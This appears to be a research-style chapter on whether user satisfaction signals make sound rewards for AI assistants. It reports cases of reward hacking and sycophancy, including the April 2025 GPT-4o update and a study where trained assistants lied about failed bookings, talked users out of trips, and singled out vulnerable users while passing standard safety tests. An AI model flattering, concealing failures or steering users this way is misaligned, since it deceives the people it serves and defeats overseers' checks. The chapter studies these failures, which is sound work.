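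Often people do not know what they want until they have talked about it. *OnGoal* (Coscia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes an analyst who begins by asking about overall sales trends and ends up looking for seasonal patterns. Someone writing a story may ask for more imagery and later decide there is too much of it. Goal-tracking software usually chooses from a list of goals that its designers fixed in advance, and Coscia and colleagues argue that this suits such conversations badly. Their chat program uses a language model to infer goals from each message, combine them with earlier ones, and show the user how well each reply meets them. In a study of 20 people doing a writing task, those who used it spent less time and effort reaching their goals.

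A developer could turn the inferred goals into a reward, but would have to decide when to read them. In ending C of the table, the user has agreed to postpone the trip and accepted a reminder for October. In the last row, which is a new case, the assistant mentions a cheaper flight on Thursday and the user takes it.

| Conversation | Goal as first stated | Goal by the end |
|---|---|---|
| A: the user books the Friday flight | met | met |
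| C: the user gives up the trip and gets a reminder | not met | met |
| The user books the cheaper Thursday flight | not met | met |

If the developer scores the assistant against the user's first request, it gets no credit for useful advice, but scoring it against the final request gives it full credit for talking the user out of the trip. Neither score distinguishes the two conversations, because in both the user changed their goal after listening to the assistant. The conversations differ in what the user knew at that point. One user had heard the true price of another flight, and the other had not heard that the booking had failed.

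## User satisfaction as the measure of success

When a user gives up a trip or switches to a cheaper flight, a list of goals can't show whether the change was for the better. A developer can instead rely on the user's judgment by collecting satisfaction signals, such as a thumbs-up, a rating, thanks or a return visit.

### The case for trusting users

In ordinary RLHF, paid annotators compare replies using researchers' guidelines. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, argue that these annotators may not share users' priorities. Their team at Meta wants to train on what users themselves like. Users also know things that an annotator can't, such as whether a recipe suits what they have in the kitchen or a letter sounds like them.

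*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes further advantages. An annotator usually judges a question out of context, whereas a user asks in the middle of a real task and keeps correcting the assistant as the task changes. Evidence from users grows with use, while a developer has to pay for every annotation. It also stays current, because people's requests change with their circumstances.

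The idea is older than language models. In 1997, Marilyn Walker and colleagues proposed PARADISE, a framework for evaluating spoken dialogue systems, which took user satisfaction as the thing to maximize. It models performance as task success minus the costs of the dialogue:

performance = α × N(κ) − Σ wᵢ × N(cᵢ)

κ measures how well the system did the task, after allowing for chance. Each cᵢ is a measure that counts against the system, such as the number of turns or the share of turns used for repair, and N puts all the measures on a common scale. Users fill in a satisfaction survey, and a regression finds the weights α and wᵢ that best predict their answers. The developers who gave 20 points for a correct booking and took off 1 per turn chose those numbers by hand. With PARADISE, they could have used survey answers to estimate how many extra turns a correct booking was worth to users.

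The estimate depends on when users fill in the survey. If a system often confirms bookings that have failed, as in ending B, and users answer as soon as the call ends, many users whose bookings failed will report being satisfied, so the regression will give task success a smaller weight. That weight would correctly describe what pleased people during the call, but most of them would give task success much more weight after finding out at the airport that they had no booking.

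### Hearts as a reward

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart, and they do so for about 0.1% of replies. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million replies, a tenth of them with hearts, to estimate the probability that a reply would get a heart. They tested the model on ten earlier versions of the assistant, and its scores correlated at 0.95 with the hearts those versions had received from real users.

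They then trained three versions of a new assistant. All three were rewarded for helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, and safety, with a weight of 0.3, using reward models that learned from annotators. The weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
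|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The training worked in the sense that users gave more hearts. The replies changed mostly in tone, becoming more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

The farewells were a side effect of training on hearts. People often give a heart as they leave, so in the training data a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average reply to have one, and the assistant learned to say goodbye. In one example, a user greets it, and it answers that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, whereas CollabLLM learned to ask needless ones. In conversation analysis terms, the assistant had started to close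 conversations without any sign that the user was ready to stop.

The extra farewells probably added very few hearts. In 100,000 replies, the version with the highest weight used "bye" about 2,080 more times than the baseline and received 28 more hearts. If those extra farewells drew hearts at twice the average rate, they account for about two of the 28. Training can evidently spread a habit widely even when the habit adds little reward.

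Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they predict whether people come back. When hearts' share of a new user's first-day reactions was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. This supports using hearts to measure satisfaction, but return visits are also a satisfaction signal and may have the same faults.

The reward model also had two weaknesses that matter for the flight booking. It could not reliably distinguish factual replies from false ones, so it might score ending B as highly as ending A, the real booking. It also sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, because users seldom react warmly to being refused. Han and colleagues left this bias in and relied on the safety reward to counteract it. An honest report of a failed booking disappoints the user in much the same way, but a safety reward based on detecting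 harmful content would not offset the resulting low score.

### Learning from what users say next

Most users never press a feedback button, but their replies can also show whether they were satisfied. Jin and colleagues used a language model to classify the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. Only 1.25% of messages expressed praise or satisfaction. In another 26.5%, the user tried again and gave some indication of what had been wrong, such as by asking for more detail. After the fifth turn, 83% of user messages were of this kind.

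Jin and colleagues have a model use these complaints to rewrite the replies that users were unhappy with. Training then makes each rewrite more likely and the original reply less likely. The method also summarizes each user's past conversations in a short description of their preferences, so the assistant can learn to suit different people. In a study with ten participants, who judged 50 replies each, the trained model beat the original model in 72.6% of comparisons.

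Most of the method's benefit depends on a filter separate from the users' own feedback. Jin and colleagues score each rewrite with a reward model and discard those that score lower than the original, along with other low-quality examples. The model gained 23.4 points on their test of user preference with the filter but 2.5 points without it, because many of the complaints were harmful, inconsistent or unclear.

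*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examined the same kind of evidence and reached a less encouraging conclusion. It used WildChat and LMSYS, the latter collected from a website where people compare models. In long conversations, more than half of the later user messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. The rare praise was not a reliable sign of a good reply. In LMSYS, the requests that led to praise were of lower quality than average, and many came from people trying to get a model to do something harmful. These users told the model "great job" when it complied and encouraged it to continue.

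Liu and colleagues then tried to train models on the feedback. Encouraging the replies that users had praised and discouraging those they had criticized gave mixed results. One model's score on a test of short questions did not change, while its score on a harder test fell from 26.0 to 21.3. The researchers also had a stronger model rewrite the criticized replies, either with the user's complaint or from the original request alone. They trained two small models on rewrites from each of the two collections. Across these four comparisons, including the complaint improved scores on the short questions in three but lowered scores on the harder test in all four. One explanation they suggest is that the harder test has clear, complete instructions, which a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow less closely.

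Different signals can lead to conflicting conclusions about what users like. Training on hearts made Meta's assistant bubbly, but when Jin and colleagues used a model to infer the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users, 84.5% seemed to want a serious, formal tone and 4.9% a casual one. The two groups were using different products for different purposes, which may explain the whole difference. But a developer with only one of these signals could easily mistake it for what users in general want.

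The simplest method computes a reward from particular words in the user's next message. In *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, by Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026), words such as "incorrect" and "redo" contribute −1, and words such as "thanks" and "continue" contribute up to +1. If the user seems to have changed the subject, the program shrinks the reward, since the message may not be about the last reply. Like any reward for thanks, this one can reward the assistant for steering the user.

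However, Hao and colleagues use the reward only to adjust which of a user's stored preferences the assistant looks up (such as a wish to see every step of an algebra problem), not to train the language model. A "thanks" after a false confirmation would at worst make the assistant a little more likely to look up the user's preference for aisle seats. With 60 simulated users, the method completed 55.2% of tasks, against 52.0% for the same system without the learned adjustment, though users had to write slightly more. A crude signal can therefore be good enough when it affects only small, harmless choices, but it would be dangerous as a reward for everything the assistant says.

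### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of a satisfaction signal came with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

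Adding a useful signal to the reward can make it favor flattery over honesty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.4 on predicted thumbs-up ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The total reward is a weighted average of the two scores.

| Weight on thumbs | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
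| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

Neither score has changed, but the flattering reply becomes the better one to give at some weight between 0.2 and 0.4. A developer who tests a small weight and sees no harm may still see harm with a slightly larger one, or after adding a second signal that also favours agreeable replies.

OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who were given the update also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI put more weight on the users' response and released the update. It has since called this the wrong decision.

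The trial with users was almost certain to go well, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also part of the new reward. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model that learns to flatter will do well in both training and the trial. The expert testers were useful because they applied a different measure.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to treat personality and behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when its metrics are good.

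OpenAI's explanation remains an informed judgement, because the company has not published a test that separates the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from that of the other changes. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Whether that would be enough depends on whether people eventually realise that flattery has misled them.

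### Why people like being told they are right

An experiment can separate the effect of flattery from other differences between models. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how common flattery was. They gave 11 models requests for personal advice, and the models endorsed the user's actions about 50% more often than people did. One set of requests consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts whose writers had been judged at fault by other members. On average, the models told 51% of these writers that they were not at fault.

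In the main experiment, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an assistant for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned them to a sycophantic assistant, which endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models did, or a non-sycophantic one. Afterwards, everyone rated how right they had been, how willing they were to repair the relationship, such as by apologizing, and how good the assistant's replies were. Another 804 people read a dispute and one reply to it, and answered as if they were the person who wrote in.

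| Sycophantic compared with non-sycophantic | Reading about a dispute | Discussing their own |
|---|---|---|
| belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| rating of the replies | +9% | +9% |

People also trusted the sycophantic assistant more and said they were more likely to use it again. A developer who rewarded high ratings, trust or return visits would therefore favour the assistant that left people surer of themselves and less willing to apologize.

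This is close to steering, since the assistant changed what people believed and those same people rated it higher. One reason may be that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or how things might look to them. A user who reads such a reply has no way to notice what is missing and nothing to object to.

The experiment has limits as a measure of harm. In the live conversations, the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, and some participants may have been in the right. For them, a firm apology might have been a mistake. Participants also reported only what they intended to do, and the researchers did not check whether they apologized. But participants were randomly assigned to an assistant, so the differences in belief and in ratings must come from the replies. The ratings rose without any evidence that the advice was better, and in the written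 disputes they rose for replies that contradicted the judgement of most people who had read the story.

### Which conversations with Claude users approve of

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar effects in real use. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, the company that makes the assistant Claude, and the team analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with it in one week of December 2025. They wanted to know how often an assistant disempowers its user. By their definition, this happens to the extent that a conversation moves the user towards any of the following:

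- false beliefs about the world, which they call reality distortion;
- judgements of right and wrong, or of what matters, that are not true to the user's own values (value judgement distortion);
- actions that do not fit those values (action distortion).

A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could have these effects. For example, a conversation has severe potential for reality distortion if the assistant confirms a user's theory about a government plot. It has potential for value judgement distortion if a user keeps asking whether they are a good person and treats the answer as final, and for action distortion if a user lets the assistant write every message to their partner.

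Claude Haiku 4.5 removed conversations where none of this could apply, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from none to severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. The researchers also searched for signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or writing "I should have listened to my own intuition" after sending a message Claude had drafted.

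Severe cases were rare and concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with fewer than 1% of those about software. Potential was also more common when users were vulnerable, attached to the assistant, dependent on it or inclined to treat it as an authority.

The researchers then examined a separate collection of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They compared the share of thumbs-up in each group of conversations with the baseline, which is the share across the whole collection. The table combines these results with rates from the December sample, some of which come from Anthropic's own summary of the study.

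| Type of distortion | Severe potential | Signs that it happened | Approval with moderate or severe potential | Approval with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 | above baseline | above baseline |
| Value judgement | 1 in 2,100 | none found | above baseline | below baseline |
| Action | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 | above baseline | below baseline |

The researchers found signs of actual value judgement distortion only in the rated conversations, so the table gives an approval rate for it but lists no cases in the December sample.

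Higher approval for conversations with disempowerment potential is not alarming in itself. Someone who asks for help with a difficult message and gets a good one has reason to be pleased, even if the assistant wrote every word. Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings may partly reflect a genuine wish to defer to someone else. The users themselves usually asked for the verdicts and scripts, and seldom objected to what they got. By the definition of steering used here, an assistant that gives people what they ask for is steering them only if they would reject its methods if they saw them clearly.

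The last column shows that people who had acted on the assistant's words and regretted it gave fewer thumbs-up. People who had adopted false beliefs, and in some cases acted on them, kept approving. Most of them said they still held those beliefs, although some had lost money, damaged relationships or got into legal trouble. These users were sincerely satisfied, and their ratings were high because the assistant had misled them or helped them mislead themselves.

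Low ratings from people who acted on bad advice don't establish that ratings become reliable at that point, because the researchers often identified distorted actions and judgements by the user's expressions of regret. People who regret a conversation will naturally rate it lower. Those who sent a message that didn't reflect their values and never noticed, or never returned to say so, would not be in the group. The low ratings show that users can rate a conversation lower once they recognize the harm, but not how often they recognize it.

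The data have other limits. People choose whether to rate a conversation, and they probably do so most often when it was unusually good or bad. The classifiers make mistakes, and the summaries did not always match the conversations. Above all, nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. Perhaps people who ask about their relationships give higher ratings whatever the reply, although the pattern held within every subject the researchers checked. The experiment by Cheng and colleagues made the missing comparison for one kind of reply, and otherwise similar people rated the sycophantic version higher.

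The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also grew over the year, most sharply from about June 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the kinds of conversation people chose to rate had changed.

### Does a preference model correct the problem?

Developers seldom train assistants directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They more often use a reward model, or preference model, trained on human comparisons of replies. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

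Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, and the researchers kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and Opus labelled every reply as disempowering or not. For instance, if a user asked whether to leave their partner, a flat yes would count as disempowering, while a reply that helped them work out what they wanted would not.

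The researchers used best-of-N sampling, which means taking N of the replies and keeping the one that the preference model scores highest. A larger N selects more strongly for high scores, so it gives a quick estimate of what training would do. The share of disempowering replies would rise with N if the preference model tended to score them above other replies, and fall if it tended to score them below. The share changed little as N increased.

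The preference model did not clearly favour disempowering replies, which is a better result than the raw thumbs ratings would suggest, but a developer could not rely on it to remove them. The test used artificial conversations chosen to be difficult, and the labels were noisy. Opus sometimes gave different labels to replies with the same advice because one of them added a phrase like "but you know best". An assistant could learn to add the phrase without changing its advice.

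### Following advice without gaining from it

A developer might try to avoid the weaknesses of ratings by measuring how often users follow an assistant's advice, since people presumably follow advice they think is good. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 2,302 people, representative of the UK population. Of the participants who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later reported following its advice. Yet as a group they had no lasting gain in well-being compared with participants who had a casual conversation with it.

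According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, 60% of people had followed the advice when researchers asked them two weeks after the conversation, even when the problem was severe and the stakes were high.

If a developer rewarded compliance by giving a reward of 1 for each user who reported following the assistant's advice, these conversations would earn an average of 0.75, with no sign that following the advice left people better off. The assistant could raise its score by suggesting easier things or by pressing users harder.

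The trial does not show that the advice was bad. Two weeks is a short time in a career, and making a dentist appointment is sensible even though it may not make someone happier. People also don't follow advice blindly. *Tailored to you* (2026), a later study of personalized assistants, cites an experiment in which people adopted moral advice from an AI much less often when its reasons were poor. Compliance is therefore some evidence that the advice sounded reasonable, but language models are especially good at making advice sound reasonable.

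### When approval is evidence of success

A satisfaction signal can separate success from compliance only if people who got what they needed approve more often than people who merely went along. The ratio of the two rates measures how much the signal is worth:

L = P(approval | success) / P(approval | compliance without success)

Suppose nine in ten conversations that end with a confirmed booking are like ending A and one is like ending B, so the odds that a booking is real are 9 to 1. If 90% of users in both groups give a thumbs-up right after the chat, L, the ratio of the two approval rates, is 1, and the odds stay at 9 to 1 whichever rating a user gives. If the developer waits until after the day of the flight, perhaps 80% of users in A and 5% in B will still approve. L is then 16, and a thumbs-up raises the odds to 144 to 1. The later rating is more informative because users have learned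 what happened, though they were no less honest before.

In general, using these signals to measure success confuses it with compliance when users have to give them before finding out how things went, or have only the assistant's word for it. A visitor to the shopping mall who gave the robot 6 out of 7 for its directions had probably not yet tried to follow them. The signals also fail when users mean something else by them, as when people use thanks or a heart to say goodbye, or say "okay" to a proposal because they are tired of arguing.

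Satisfaction ratings are much more reliable when the user can check the result independently. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding*, studied 378 programming conversations and found that satisfaction fell as they went on and more of the work became correcting errors. A programmer can run the code and see that it doesn't work, whatever the assistant says. But satisfaction varied with the task too, and was lower for improving existing code than for looking up information, so a developer should compare ratings within one kind of task.

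Specific complaints are also good evidence, and users can make them before the outcome is known. If the assistant suggests postponing the trip and the user writes, "Well, it's my sister's birthday," the method of Jin and colleagues could treat the message as a sign that the suggestion was wrong and train the assistant towards a reply that took the birthday into account, even though the user says "thanks" at the end. In ending B, the user has nothing to complain about yet, so the method would have nothing to train on.

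Waiting for a later rating solves the problem in B but not in every version of C. The table gives plausible ratings for the four endings, using the version of C in which the assistant invents an airport strike.

| Ending | Rating when the chat ends | Rating after the day of the flight |
|---|---|---|
| A: booked | high | high |
| B: falsely confirmed | high | low |
| C: talked out of the trip by an invented strike | high | high, unless the user learns that there was no strike |
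| D: honestly reported | low or none | mixed, from those who answer |

The user in C stayed at home and has no reason to check whether the airport was open. They may remain grateful for years, like the Claude users who kept approving of conversations that had left them with false beliefs. The user in D may come to appreciate having heard the truth in time to book elsewhere, but someone who left without a word is unlikely to return to rate the conversation. A developer who averages the ratings they receive will leave out many of the people the assistant was honest with.

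Even so, only the user in C can say how much the trip mattered. The airline's record shows that no booking exists, and a news report would show that there was no strike, but neither shows whether the user is sorry to have missed the birthday or relieved to have had an excuse. The user's opinion would be worth having once they knew there had been no strike.

These judgements all assume that the assistant has not yet been trained on the signal. A goodbye was a fair sign that a conversation had ended well until Han and colleagues rewarded their assistant for earning hearts. The most heavily trained version then repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

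## Steering: how rewards come to favour it, and how well it works

Besides needless goodbyes, which are only a nuisance, a reward can favour habits that change what users believe or plan to do, such as talking them out of a trip when the booking fails. A developer who wants to prevent this needs a definition of steering that excludes good advice.

### What counts as steering

Steering differs from other influence in its means, which the user did not ask for and would not endorse if they saw them. Whether influence counts as steering therefore depends on how the assistant moved the user, not on whether the user ended up better off or what the assistant intended. A trained assistant may dissuade travellers without intending to steer them, only because dissuasion has earned reward.

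The last part of the definition suggests a test, which is to show the user everything the assistant did, including what it left out and why that reply scored well, and ask whether they mind. Few users would accept the explanation in ending C, which would be roughly "Your booking failed. I didn't tell you, because people thank me more often when I suggest staying at home."

| | What the assistant does about the Lisbon trip | Did the user ask for it? | Would the user object on seeing how it worked? |
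|---|---|---|---|
| Informing | mentions that Thursday's flight costs half as much | no | no |
| Requested persuasion | gives reasons to stay at home, after the user writes "I can't afford this, talk me out of it" | yes | not if the reasons are true |
| Flattery | praises the user's taste in cities | no | perhaps, but it changes little |
| Steering | asks whether the trip is really necessary and hides the failed booking | no | yes |

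OpenAI (2025) gives an example of requested persuasion in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. A user writes that taxes are bad and adds "Change my mind." Under the spec, the model should argue for taxes, and replying that everyone is entitled to their opinion is a violation. But a false figure in the answer could still be steering, because a user who asks for one-sided arguments has not asked for invented statistics.

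Flattery overlaps with steering. Praising someone's taste in cities doesn't push them toward any particular belief or action, but telling someone in the middle of a quarrel that they are entirely right may make them less willing to apologize, as Cheng and colleagues found. Flattery becomes steering when it changes what the user believes or does and the user would object if they learned that the assistant praised them because praise scored well. Steering can also be unflattering, as in ending C, where the assistant disagrees with the user about whether to go at all.

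### A warning, a tutor and a welcome nudge

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a flight three days after a lung operation. The assistant warns that flying so soon can be dangerous and suggests asking the surgeon first. The user did not ask for medical advice, and the warning frightens them into postponing. This is still not steering, because a user who looked into the reason for the warning would find only a true and relevant risk. If the assistant had exaggerated the danger because the booking system was down, the user would have good reason to object.

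OpenAI's Model Spec includes a harder case, in which a user who hasn't slept for two nights feels close to universal truths and wants the cheapest flight to Iceland the next day. In the approved reply, the assistant doesn't look for flights. It says the user may be making a big decision impulsively, encourages rest, and suggests talking to a professional or a loved one. This looks like ending C, and the user would probably object to it at the time, but the assistant is open about its real reason.

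We can say that this user would endorse the reply only if we imagine them rested and well. That seems fair here, but it is dangerous to let the assistant make this argument, because it could justify talking users out of almost anything by deciding they were in no state to judge.

In another example from the Spec, an operator tells the assistant to give a 14-year-old algebra student hints and never the full solution. The student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. OpenAI wants the assistant to keep to hints, and the approved reply begins by asking how to turn the description of a garden into an equation. A student who signed up to learn algebra would probably endorse this, but one who just wants to finish the homework would not. Even for the second student, withholding the answer is closer to refusing a service than to steering, because the student knows the assistant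 is withholding it and can get it elsewhere. The assistant would be steering if it pretended not to know the answer.

The hardest case is Yao's exhausted employee, who refuses several times, then finishes the report and is glad of it afterwards. Being pleased with a result is different from endorsing how it came about. The employee might well be glad that the assistant kept nagging, but feel differently about another of its methods. In Yao's story, the assistant answers one refusal by listing the employee's past achievements and saying that it knows them well. The employee would probably not mind this praise if it was sincere encouragement, but might mind if the assistant had learned that praise wears down refusals.

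The employee's gratitude can't settle this, because the conversation itself may have produced it, as with Bob's high ratings after his conversion to conspiracy theories. The definition therefore doesn't lead to a single verdict on the scene, but it implies that a developer should ask the employee about each of the methods rather than the finished report.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

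In its Model Spec, OpenAI forbids a model to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own". Its examples include psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts, emphasizing or omitting certain viewpoints, and refusing to discuss controversial topics. This wording dates from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list changes in later versions of the Spec, including some on teenagers, false premises, and clarity about what a model can do, but none on steering.

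Other parts of the Spec cover ending C, though one could argue that this rule does not, since an assistant trained to earn thanks has no agenda in the ordinary sense. OpenAI tells its models to be forthright about their actions, and counts it as lying by omission when a model deliberately withholds something that would materially change the user's understanding, as a failed booking would.

The Spec is more permissive about the operator's agenda. OpenAI forbids its models to pursue revenue for OpenAI or other language model providers. For example, if a user with little money asks about paying for ChatGPT, the model should point out that the free version may be enough. But a shop can tell the model to steer the conversation towards the shop's products, and an operator can have it argue against affirmative action without the user knowing about the instruction. An operator can also explicitly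 override the default rule against lying, although OpenAI's usage policies prohibit some forms of deception.

An airline that has overbooked Friday's flight might instruct its assistant to talk passengers out of travelling. The agenda is then the airline's, not the assistant's, but the definition used here still counts this as steering if passengers would object to the methods. A success condition needs this broader definition because a passenger who misses a birthday loses just as much whether the agenda was the airline's or the assistant's.

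The closest wording to this definition is in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants Claude to behave. It says acceptable reliance on Claude is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. Anthropic also wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, whom people return to because the friendship is good for them and not out of compulsion. It calls flattery and manipulation corrosive, and paternalism and moralizing disrespectful, so an assistant that avoided steering its users by lecturing them would still fall short.

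A user can endorse a decision on reflection without seeing how they were steered towards it. For example, a user who stayed home because of the invented airport strike could still endorse that decision without ever learning that there was no strike.

In another of Anthropic's examples, an airline tells Claude not to discuss the current weather, even if a customer asks. Anthropic thinks Claude should normally comply, because a new employee would assume the airline had a sensible reason, such as not wanting to seem to predict delays. If the customer brings up the weather, Claude should say that it can't discuss it. The customer then knows to look for a forecast elsewhere, unlike the user in ending C, who doesn't know that anything is missing.

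Models do not always follow these documents, and OpenAI acknowledges that its own models do not yet follow them fully. In *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models from six companies, GPT-4.1 scored an average of 79%, but less on avoiding political manipulation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution. Both models are old, so the audit is weak evidence about current ones. Even so, a company can forbid steering in writing while using a reward that favours it, and the reward may affect the model's behaviour more.

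### Why a reward for thanks favours dissuasion

The incentive can be worked out with invented figures. Bookings succeed 80% of the time, and users who get a ticket say thanks 95% of the time. When a booking fails, 30% of users say thanks if the assistant honestly reports the failure, and 80% do if it talks them out of the trip. With a reward of 1 for thanks and 0 otherwise, the averages are:

honest policy: 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.76 + 0.06 = 0.82

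steering policy: 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.76 + 0.16 = 0.92

Both policies book the same number of flights. The steering policy gains its extra 0.10 entirely from people who did not get one.

An honest assistant could try to catch up by booking more flights. If s is the share of bookings that succeed, its average reward is 0.30 + 0.65s, so it would need a success rate of about 95% to reach 0.92. If the failures come from the airline's computers, the assistant can't improve its success rate, but it can always learn to raise its reward by asking users whether the trip is really necessary.

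Lying earns a higher average reward than dissuasion. If users thank the assistant for a false confirmation as often as for a real one, a policy that always says the booking worked averages 0.95. If a developer notices the lies and stops rewarding them, dissuasion becomes the best policy, still 0.10 ahead of honesty.

The assistant still learns to steer users when failures are rare. If only 1% of bookings fail, the difference between the average rewards for honesty and steering shrinks to 0.005, which a developer would hardly notice. But methods such as Group Relative Policy Optimization compare conversations that start from the same point, and whenever that point is a failed booking, dissuasion still earns 0.80 and honesty 0.30. The assistant may learn this more slowly because it meets fewer such cases.

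### An assistant trained on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed in 2024 that this can happen in practice, at least with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. A language model played the user and rated the assistant's replies. The researchers trained the assistant to produce more conversations like the highest-rated ones and fewer like the lowest-rated ones, then repeated the process with the new version. Each conversation contained only one or two rounds.

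| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| therapy-style talk | supporting a harmful wish, such as to use drugs | to encourage the wish |
| booking | not mentioning that the booking had failed | to lie about it or discourage the trip |
| advice about a risky first step, such as trying smoking | the user taking the step and enjoying it | to leave out the harms |
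| political questions | agreeing with the user | to agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the model behaved well except in some of its advice about risky steps. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. In the booking setting, the assistant told some users that a failed booking had succeeded. It asked others whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather. Sometimes it acted as if it had not yet tried to book and asked for more details. Williams and colleagues found similar effects in larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family.

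In these runs, every simulated user gave feedback that the assistant could game. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having most users reward sound advice and only a few reward encouragement of harmful wishes. Each user had a short background description, which suggested that those few were gullible or too dependent on the assistant. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the assistant learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful wishes, while behaving properly with everyone else. The result did not depend on telling the assistant that these users were gullible.

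Another invented example shows why so small a group is enough. Encouragement earns a reward of 0.9 from the vulnerable users and 0.1 from the rest, while sound advice earns 0.4 from the vulnerable users and 0.7 from the rest.

| Policy, when 2% of users are vulnerable | Average reward |
|---|---|
| encourage everyone | 0.116 |
| give everyone sound advice | 0.694 |
| encourage the vulnerable, advise the rest | 0.704 |

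An assistant that had to treat all users alike would give sound advice. If it can tell users apart, it can gain an extra 0.01 in reward by harming 2% of them, and the ratings from the other 98% do not penalise this.

Tests that average over ordinary prompts are likely to miss this. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained assistant scored the same as the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Even the assistants trained entirely on gameable users often scored no worse.

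One of the two remedies the researchers tried was to mix ordinary safety data into the training. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up three quarters of the mix, but it improved scores on the standard tests. A developer who relied on those tests would have thought the assistant had become safer.

They also had GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations before the assistant could learn from them. They tried four versions, including one based on a written list of principles and one that rated harm on a five-point scale. Vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the veto removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the assistant still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones.

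In the booking setting, the veto stopped the assistant from learning to lie, but the assistant learned to dissuade people from booking instead. The sum above would predict this, since the veto removed the policy worth 0.95 and left the one worth 0.92. In one respect the result was worse, because dissuasion is harder to detect than a false confirmation.

Williams and colleagues also let a trained assistant write out private reasoning before it replied to users in the therapy setting. In that reasoning, the assistant nearly always justified the harmful reply by appealing to the user's well-being, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its reply. Even so, the assistant found a caring reason for whatever had earned reward, which calls for caution about letting an assistant decide when users are too tired or upset to know what is good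 for them.

### How much depends on the simulation

The obvious objection is that all of this feedback came from language models rather than real people, and the models were following instructions that the researchers wrote. One could say that the researchers built users who reward bad behaviour and then discovered that training produces the behaviour those users reward.

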